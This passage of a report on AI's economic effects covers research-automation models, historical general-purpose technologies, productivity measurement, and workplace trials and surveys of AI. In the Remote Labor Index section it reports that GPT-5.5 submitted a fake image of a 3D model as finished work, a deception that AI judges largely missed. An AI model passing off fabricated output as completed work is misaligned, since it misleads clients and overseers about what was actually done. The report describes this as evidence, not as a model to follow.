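One reason is that research in the model takes a fixed share of GDP each year, whatever AI does, and uses the same mix of goods and labour as the rest of the economy. So if AI raises GDP by 32%, it raises research input by the same 32%. The other reason is that most of the rise in GDP comes after 2027, so the additional research has only a year or two to produce anything. If research input stayed 32% higher, there would eventually be 10% more ideas.

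The time limit would matter less if AI helped research more than it helped other work. If AI had doubled research input at the start of 2027, the same equation would put the stock of ideas 4.5% higher by 2030, about seven times the 0.6% in the extreme scenario. The 0.6% measures the extra ideas a richer economy would produce by spending the same share of its income on research, so it is weak evidence of what AI could do in a laboratory.

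Korinek and colleagues call their figure "likely a lower bound" and name the feedbacks they leave out. In their model, new ideas make people more productive but never automate a task or improve AI itself. Any gains from AI improving AI are already included in the assumed saving per use, which the authors choose for each scenario. The model therefore cannot produce an explosion driven by research, whatever values a user enters.

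### The research tasks left to people

How much AI could speed up a laboratory depends on which tasks it can do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) divides research into tasks done by people and tasks done by machines, and asks how much AI could speed up research on a fixed budget. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones of the earlier simulations.)

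In his main example the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had found about that value for the median of several hundred scientific and technical fields, though they compared different mixes of people, not people with machines. Machines and other non-labour costs take about a third of research spending. If every machine became infinitely productive at what it already does, and the laboratory spent the money it saved on its remaining tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of

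(1 / (1 − 1/3))² = 2.25

This is the earlier formula for making a group of tasks free when the freed resources can move. The factor is smaller if AI improves only some of the machines. When half of the non-labour tasks are jobs such as running a telescope, infinitely good AI on the other half speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

Larger gains require AI to take over tasks from people. Benjamin Jones supposes that people now do half of all research tasks. His formula then gives these speed-ups.

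| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Machines ten times as productive as now | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |

However intelligent machines become, they cannot make research ten times as fast until they have taken over slightly more than half of what researchers do. Beyond that point, the share of tasks they cover matters more than how productive they are. Machines that are only ten times as productive as today's but cover 80% of people's tasks would speed up research more than infinitely productive machines that cover half.

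Benjamin Jones supports the low elasticity with his own experience. A computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is good evidence about automating one task, but weaker evidence about AI that can also read the literature, write the code and draft the paper. The more tasks one system covers, the further down the table a field moves. Jones expects pure mathematics and software design to move much further than drug development or particle physics.

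He also describes a "double bottleneck". Within each field, the slowest tasks hold back discovery. Across the economy, the fields that advance slowly hold back output, as in Baumol's cost disease. A tenfold acceleration in mathematics and software would therefore raise growth far less than tenfold. The effect could still be important. He points out that if AI raised TFP growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people 150 years from now would be about 50 times as rich as today, compared with 15 times at the old rate.

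### When research feeds on itself

Benjamin Jones calculates his speed-ups with a fixed research budget and does not let faster research produce better AI, which would speed up research again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek et al., 2026) drops both restrictions. In this model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and a richer economy spends more on all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, this happens within six years once AI has fully automated software research and 5% of research in other sectors.

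A simplified loop shows what "strong enough" means. Suppose AI does all software research, and doubling the research eventually yields r doublings in how much work AI gets out of each computer. Each of those doublings also doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is 0.7, one initial doubling leads to another 0.7 doublings, then 0.49, and so on. The total is about 3.3 doublings, so research grows about tenfold and then stops growing. If r is 1.2, each round is bigger than the last, and growth continues without end within the model. For ideas in the economy as a whole, the corresponding number is only 0.35, so an explosion needs either a much higher value for software or help from the other loops.

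Nobody knows whether the loops are that strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating this condition, in a model that includes the economic loop, as future work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either could slow it. If computing power were short, more AI researchers would compete for the same machines.

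The number of AI researchers may also be the wrong measure of how much AI adds to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. It distinguishes *efficiency*, how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Gains in efficiency are like adding more AI researchers, but without gains in capability, they would still have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't.

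Benjamin Jones and Davidson et al. disagree less than their headline results suggest. In both accounts, software would advance very quickly if AI could do every task in software research. They differ over how much of that progress would reach the rest of the economy. According to Davidson et al., bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

By Benjamin Jones's formula, if AI is already extremely productive at its own research tasks and takes over another 5% of people's remaining ones each year, the same budget buys about 11% more research every year. With the long-run elasticity of 0.35, that would eventually add 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in ideas, for as long as the takeover continued. To raise growth before general AI arrives, AI must therefore keep taking over new research tasks, including those in laboratories and factories, and not just get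 better at the tasks it already does.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies are the first place to look for a loop of this kind, because AI already does much of their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that some of them report faster internal research. Those reports are weak evidence of a loop, because the companies sell AI and faster work on some tasks may not speed up progress overall. But AI could be helping even if progress stays steady. Chip makers needed more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate, and AI's help may similarly keep progress from slowing.

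Benjamin Jones proposes a more direct measure, which is to list the tasks in a field and count those that AI can do reliably and more cheaply than a person. His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, each graded separately. The best AI at the time could do 21% of them.

By his formula, if AI took over a fifth of what researchers do, it would speed up progress by a factor of less than four, however good it was at those tasks. Newer models can presumably do more than a fifth. But replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do all of the research.

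### Fields that depend on experiments

Outside AI companies, scientists mostly use AI as an assistant. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model such an assistant as a tool that helps people search through huge numbers of possible combinations, such as molecules or designs. They expect it to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where surprising observations are scarce. They also expect it to help more with designing things than with choosing questions.

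Suppose an assistant of this kind permanently let every researcher do the work of 1.2 researchers. Under the idea production function, the stock of ideas would be 2.6% larger after ten years and about 7% larger in the long run. During the first decade, the stock would grow about a quarter of a percentage point faster per year.

The gain would be smaller if laboratories did not also get a fifth more equipment, because hypotheses would then accumulate faster than anyone could test them. The remaining work can also be hard to automate. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools may also create new tasks for people.

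Mathematicians do not have to wait for experiments, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof with little computing power, as one did for the four color theorem. AI researchers have to test a new training method in experiments that take up computing power.

Drug development is at the other end of the range, because AI can find a candidate drug faster but cannot shorten the time it takes to see whether the drug works in patients. In September 2026 the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, 2026).

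If a drug took four years to find and eight to test, an AI that found it instantly would shorten the whole process by only a third. AI might do more good by choosing better candidates. If it raised the share that survive trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each trial would take just as long. This would redesign research around its slowest step, but only the trials themselves can show whether AI's candidates are better.

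### Which discoveries can raise output soon

A discovery raises output only when somebody uses it to produce something. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extraordinary result, but firms will probably have little use for it in the next few years, since hardly any production process needed it. The methods behind it may matter sooner, for example if the same models can check that important software has no errors. The drug rentosertib has a clear use but cannot reach patients outside clinical trials before about 2029. New materials and machines will also take time to raise output, because somebody has to test them and then build the factories.

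Software is the exception because a company can release a better program to all its customers on the day it is ready, and a better AI model can help with office work across the economy within weeks. Research on AI is therefore the most likely way for AI's discoveries to raise output before 2030, well ahead of any broad rise in the stock of ideas. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, this research would increase the number of tasks AI can do and the gain from each use, and could move the economy from the modest path towards the substantial one. Customers would still have to change how they work before much of that gain reached national output.

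## What steam, electricity and computers did to growth

Businesses took decades to reorganize their work around earlier technologies. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after 1850. Electric motors first drove factory machines in the 1880s, but American factories made their big productivity gains in the 1920s. American firms spent heavily on computers through the 1970s and 1980s before national productivity growth picked up in 1995. Whether AI will take as long to raise productivity depends on what caused these delays, and the causes differed from case to case.

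### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that general-purpose technologies create opportunities for further invention rather than provide finished solutions. An improvement in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Cheap electric power, for example, made it worth designing machine tools with their own motors. Each new use then enlarges the market for the core technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it again.

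Economists have applied the label "general-purpose technology" freely. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, mention lists of such technologies that include waterwheels, lasers and the factory system, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. Applying the label to AI is therefore of little use for prediction until somebody checks which of the features AI has.

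*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) examines whether generative AI shows wide use, follow-on inventions and continued improvement in the core technology. The evidence is strongest for continued improvement. A graphics processor that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of almost 60 in those 17 years, and better training methods cut the cost of AI further.

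Follow-on inventions are plentiful too. Baily and colleagues list the chat window that made language models easy to use, assistants built into office software, and agents that debug programs or submit insurance claims. Most of these improve access to the model, and few involve redesigning the workplace. Baily and colleagues call it an open question whether firms will reorganise on the scale that a true general-purpose technology requires.

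AI use is spreading, but unevenly. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the American information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. In Anthropic's records from early 2025, occupations whose share of Claude use exceeded their share of employment accounted for only about an eighth of American workers.

Baily and colleagues have weaker evidence that generative AI also makes research more productive, as the microscope did. American patents related to AI rose by half, but they had already reached that level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. These patents also measure research into AI rather than research done with its help.

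### Steam in Britain

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, splits steam's effect on British growth into capital deepening and total factor productivity (TFP). Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from steam engines made up 2.2% of national income, so capital deepening added 3.9% × 2.2%, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.05 points through TFP, for a total of 0.14. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways, which depended on steam.

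| Period | Yearly growth in steam horsepower per worker | Steam engines' share of income | Engines' contribution to growth (points a year) | Engines and railways together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.14 | 0.21 |

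Steam horsepower per worker grew about as fast in the eighteenth century as in the late nineteenth. Steam engines contributed 14 times as much to growth in the later period, mainly because they had become a much larger part of the economy. Likewise, the use of AI can double every year and still add almost nothing to national growth while AI's share of income is tiny.

Steam's share stayed small for so long because steam power was expensive. In a Lancashire cotton mill, one horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Engineers knew that high pressure would save fuel, and Cornish tin mines adopted it early because coal was expensive there. But high pressure was not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

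Until then, mill owners had good reason to keep their waterwheels. Water still supplied as much power as steam in 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most service businesses hardly used any. Steam spread slowly more because the technology was immature than because managers were stubborn.

Railways had an effect sooner. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of GDP. Railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth between 1830 and 1850, and 0.26 between 1850 and 1870. Once Britain had built most of its network, the contribution fell to 0.07.

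Crafts's totals leave out steamships, which became important after 1870, and any gains that other businesses got from steam without paying for them. For example, cheap and steady power let manufacturers gather in cities and specialise. Including these effects would raise the later figures most, so the delay would look longer.

### Electricity in American factories

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors provided less than 5%, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!), which describes the economic historian Paul David's work. Factories had been using electric motors for about 16 years by then. David and Wright put the electric share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

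Productivity responded late but very strongly. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. By 1929, factories got 76% more output from the same inputs than they had in 1919. The gain across the whole private economy was 22%.

A factory built for steam had one large engine, which turned heavy shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, owners installed electric motors that each turned a section of shaft for a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, let them keep the building, the shafts and the layout. With unit drive, each machine got its own motor and the shafts were no longer needed. Walls no longer had to hold them up, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could place machines in the order the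 work passed through them, and could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

Most owners waited because tearing down a factory that still worked would have cost more than it saved on power. Electricity from the grid became much cheaper after about 1914, when utilities built large power stations and connected them over wider areas. The investment boom of the 1920s then led manufacturers to build new plants, which they designed around unit drive.

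The labour market also changed during electrification. The First World War interrupted mass immigration from Europe, and American legislation in the early 1920s ended it. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these changes in the labour market.

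The evidence suggests that electricity contributed a lot to the rise in productivity growth. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital also rose more in the industries that electrified more. But higher wages also affected nearly every industry, and a correlation across industries cannot separate the effect of new motors from that of the new management that came with them. The evidence therefore does not justify crediting growth of 5% a year to electric motors alone, or expecting it from AI just because AI belongs to the same class of technology.

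### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) describes how this became known as a paradox. American productivity growth had slowed sharply in the early 1970s, just as businesses began to buy computers in large numbers.

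Crafts compares his results for steam with the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's figures for American business. The table groups these figures into contributions from computers, software and telecommunications, and contributions from everything else. All figures are in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing and telecoms equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
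| Rising productivity in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

The last row rises by more than a point, and computing accounts for all of it. The contribution of everything else barely changed in a quarter of a century, which makes it hard to find another cause for the boom. This does not prove that growth would have been a point lower without computers, because firms might have spent the money on other equipment.

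Computing already contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, half of the total and nearly twice the contribution of steam and railways at their peak. Some of the gap between computing and steam arises because American statisticians allow generously for improvements in computer quality, but Crafts estimates that this adds less than 0.2 points. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, an earlier comparison by Crafts that also covered electricity, suggests that the true paradox is why economists expected more from computers sooner. Solow could not see the computer age in the statistics because growth from other sources had fallen, and computers made up only part of the loss.

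The computer-era productivity boom lasted about nine years. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson puts US labour productivity growth at nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 and about 1.5% in the 2010s, almost exactly the rate of the early 1990s. By the 2010s, computers' share of income had also passed its peak. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour permanently about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a level effect, as opposed to a lasting increase in the growth rate.

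### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how national accounts measure investment. A new $100 million factory counts as investment, and therefore as output. But if a firm spends the same amount on developing an AI model, redesigning its work and retraining its staff, much of that counts as a running cost, as Sytsma points out. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show how this makes productivity look too low in a new technology's early years and too high later.

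The ten surveyors in the earlier example produce $800,000 of value added a year. Suppose two of them spend two years reorganising the firm around AI instead of inspecting houses. They sort old records, write new procedures and train their colleagues. Value added drops by a fifth, to $640,000 a year. In the third year all ten inspect houses again, and the new way of working raises value added to $1,040,000.

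| | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in the accounts, per year | $800,000 | $640,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Investment missing from the accounts, per year | $0 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 80 | 130 |
| Corrected TFP | 100 | 100 | 120 |

During the reorganisation, the two surveyors are producing something worth at least the $160,000 a year their inspections would have brought in, or the firm would not have asked them to do it. Productivity never fell if that investment is counted as output.

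After the reorganisation, the correction lowers the estimate of TFP growth instead of raising it. The firm has invested $320,000 in reorganising. If such an investment has to earn 25% a year to cover its cost and its gradual loss of value, $80,000 of the yearly gain is a return on capital that the statisticians never recorded. Only the remaining $160,000, or 20% of the original output, is a rise in TFP, while the official figure would be 30%.

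When many firms do this at once, the country's measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. After adjusting for unrecorded investment connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. Spread over four or five decades of investment in computers, that gap comes to between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points a year. Mismeasurement on that scale could hide a modest effect from AI for some time, but not growth of 10% a year.

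Syverson warns that the period of understatement can last well over a decade, so slow measured growth does not show that AI has failed. It is also not evidence that firms are building valuable new capital, since the two surveyors might spend two years on procedures that nobody follows and the accounts would show the same 20% fall. Direct evidence that firms are paying for reorganisation, and that those that started early are now outperforming the rest, would support the J-curve reading. Fast measured growth needs careful interpretation too, because in the late phase some of the measured TFP growth is a return on spending from years before.

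### Booms around 2%, and the change that came before them

Syverson calculates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Gains of that size leave output 10% to 35% higher. The technologies did not raise the long-run growth trend of about 2% a year.

Baily and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of AI. Trend growth already includes the gains from machine learning and other digital technology, and those gains may be fading. If they are, generative AI would have to match them just to keep growth at its current rate.

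Technology raised the growth rate during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts's accounts for Britain imply that output per worker hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, then grew by about 0.4% a year until 1831 and by nearly 1.2% a year over the following four decades. Growth of that kind has continued ever since, with interruptions. The machines that started it could spin, pump and pull, and were further from human ability than any language model, so a lasting rise in growth evidently does not require general AI.

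Steam engines and railways account directly for only about a quarter of the growth in output per worker between 1830 and 1870. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", as people became better at finding and improving techniques of every kind. The IMF (2025) calls AI both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention.

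On this reading, AI in offices resembles the electric motor, and a lasting change in growth would have to come from AI in research. Even in the British precedent, growth took more than half a century to rise by about one percentage point.

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over two million years fit three successive periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each of the last two, output grew roughly a hundred times as fast as in the period before. He took this as weak evidence that another such change might come within a century, after which output would double in days rather than years.

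The evidence is weak. The sequence contains only two changes, too few to show that such changes come in a regular size or to predict when the next is due. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the early figures are largely guesses based on population. Hanson's account also does not help to decide whether AI short of human level could cause the next change.

*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) distinguishes two possibilities. As a general-purpose technology, AI would transform economies gradually and in stages, as electricity did. It could become a revolutionary technology if it eventually replaced human labour. The second possibility fits models in which growth explodes once human labour no longer limits it, though the British case shows that a smaller, lasting acceleration is possible well before then.

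### Whether AI can spread faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the older pattern. In his slides for a talk on their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four steps in their argument. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and experience from real use feeds back into research. Rapid progress in the laboratory therefore need not bring rapid change in the economy.

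Surveys of adoption offer some support for each side. Baily and colleagues compile American surveys by the Census Bureau, Gallup and the Pew Research Center, and one by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | November 2025 | Firms using AI, in a sample with many large companies | 88% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | Firms using AI, in a representative sample | about 17% |
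| Gallup | Late 2025 | Workers who had used AI at work | 50% |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | Workers who used it every day | 13% |
| Pew | September 2025 | Workers who used AI for at least some of their work | 21% |

Firm size explains most of the difference between 88% and 17%, since a representative sample consists almost entirely of small firms. The gap between the two Gallup figures matters more for growth. Half of all workers had tried AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, but only about one in eight used it every working day.

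Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of the people they surveyed used generative AI in 2024. They compared its spread with that of the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. People took up AI at work about as fast as they had the PC, but overall adoption, including use at home, was faster.

AI is spreading through workplaces faster than electricity spread through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power after 16 years. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT, people used AI for a tenth of the work in the tasks it affects. These measures differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. However, factories made their largest gains while the electric share was rising from half to four fifths, so at a tenth, AI is still at an early stage.

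Several causes of the older delays are much weaker for AI. The spread of steam power depended on better boilers, and steam took 80 years to become five times cheaper, while computing became almost 60 times cheaper in 17 years. Factory owners had to scrap buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas an office worker can use a new AI model on an existing computer the day the model comes out. The heavy equipment is in data centres, and firms pay to use it by the token, much as factories in the 1920s bought power from the grid instead of generating their own. This shifts the need for capital from the firms using AI to the AI industry. Baily and colleagues warn that if demand is lower than expected, investors cannot easily put data centres to another use, and past overbuilding of this kind has done substantial damage.

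AI can also do part of its own installation. Agents now read and change a company's software without a programmer directing each step, and they can draft procedures and training material. These jobs kept two surveyors away from inspections for two years. If AI halved the time the jobs took, the dip in the firm's output would last one year instead of two. No earlier general-purpose technology could help install itself, so people had to redesign factories for electric power.

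But an agent cannot grant itself a licence to practise medicine, or settle which department loses staff when two merge. In case studies of healthcare, finance, electricity and the information sector, Baily and colleagues found that regulation, skill shortages and high costs were obstacles, and that some projects had disappointed. These are the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and better models remove only some of them.

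Whether the delays have been getting shorter depends on the starting date chosen for computers. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect, and electricity about 40. Counting from the business spending of the 1970s, computers took 20 to 25 years, and another halving would put AI's main effect in the early 2030s. Baily and colleagues instead count from the transistor and the basic designs of the late 1940s, which gives computers a delay of 50 years and leaves no trend.

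The stronger argument for a shorter delay is that some causes of the earlier delays have weakened. Where work is done on a screen and mistakes do little harm, the old obstacles of cost and equipment have largely gone, and a delay of one decade looks more likely than four. Earlier forms of AI spread first among firms that had been digital since they were founded, because those firms had the least to reorganise. New companies can likewise build their work around AI from the start, as manufacturers built new plants around the electric motor. Hospitals, schools and government offices seldom face such competitors, so they will mostly have to reorganise themselves, which could well take as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

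## What experiments and surveys at work have found

Since 2023, researchers have run trials in which people used AI in their usual jobs, followed programmers through company records, and surveyed workers and executives. Most found that AI saves a lot of time on some tasks. The few who studied whole firms found much smaller gains.

### Early trials

The first studies tested chatbots and coding assistants that suggested text or code for a person to accept. The table lists five of these studies from Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that runs to March 2026. Researchers often count programmers' output in *pull requests*. Each is a set of changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the shared code.

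| Who took part | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Agents who already had an assistant and agents still waiting for it | 14% to 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Nearly 5,000 programmers at three companies | Random access to a coding assistant | 26% more pull requests |
| 758 management consultants | Random access to GPT-4 | 25% faster on tasks that suited AI, but 19 points worse on a task that did not |
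| 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya | Random access to an AI adviser for five months | No average change in revenue or profit |
| 16 experienced open-source programmers | AI allowed or forbidden at random for each of 246 tasks | 19% slower |

The least experienced support agents gained 30% to 35%, probably because the assistant gave them solutions from earlier conversations. The most skilled agents gained very little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

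The Kenyan trial is the only one in the table that measured business earnings. The average effect was zero, but owners who were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were doing badly lost 8% to 10%.

The research group METR ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 programmers working on projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%. The sample was small and the tools are now old, so that result is weak evidence about AI today. The programmers' mistake matters more, because most surveys of AI at work rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

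### Programmers with newer tools

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4% faster. Both ranges of uncertainty extend to a 9% slowdown.

But by then, many programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take AI two hours and him 20 hours. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks its results probably understate the gain.

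Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared engineers who were using an agent in early January with others who never used one. Over the next four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than the comparison predicted. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the drop could be due to chance. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the additional gain from agents. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools.

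*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Little changed at first, and the company came close to the target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice to about 1.5 times its earlier level, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. The gains were largest in newer code and barely appeared in the oldest programs.

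By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If programmers did nothing but write code, handing 90% of it to AI could have raised output tenfold. Output only roughly doubled, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the gain in output. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

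Neither company chose at random who would use the agents, and a pull request can be valuable or trivial. Writing code faster also created more work for reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo or fix stayed about the same. But according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, a larger dataset of 22,000 developers shows lasting individual gains, with review time, bugs and incidents growing several times faster than those gains.

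### From tasks to whole projects

A programmer who uses AI still defines the job and catches mistakes. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete a paid project by itself. According to The Decoder, its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

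In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the summer of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

As in the O-ring model, one bad step can spoil a whole project, so an AI can be good at most tasks and still fail most projects. If every project has ten steps, an AI that gets each step right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects. If it gets each step right 91.5% of the time, it completes 41%. Real failures are less random than in this example because some projects are harder than others, but the example shows why scores can rise so quickly once individual steps become reliable.

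Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the summer tests added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

These costs affect whether a client would use AI. Suppose a client tries AI first on every $600 project, spends the full $150, and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. With a success rate of 15.8%, the average cost is $150 + 0.842 × $600 = $655, so hiring a freelancer from the start would be cheaper. With a success rate of 41.3%, the average falls to $502, which is 16% less than the freelancer's price. The client also has to find out which projects failed, and AI is not yet a reliable judge. AI judges tested by the Center for AI Safety overestimated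 GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

The index does not measure the share of all work that AI can do. Its projects are mostly in fields such as design, video, data analysis and web development, and each comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. Much of an employee's job is working out what the brief should be. On the other hand, the index gives no credit for work that is just short of acceptable, even if a freelancer might finish it in an hour.

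### Surveys, payrolls and revenue

Surveys cover many more kinds of work than the trials do. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey, conducted with the polling company Ipsos, of 1,106 American workers about ten common tasks. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7%. The survey did not cover what those colleagues and contractors do now, so it does not show whether any of them lost their jobs.

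Workers report moderate time savings from AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of workers who used AI said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. If they saved that much each week, that is 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour job. Workers most commonly used AI to search for information or technical help.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked whether such savings change pay or hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official payroll records and compared AI users with similar non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on both earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger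 than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used AI every day.

They also looked at young workers, whose employment in these occupations had fallen in Denmark as it had in the United States. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others, which suggests that the chatbots firms had adopted by 2024 were not the cause.

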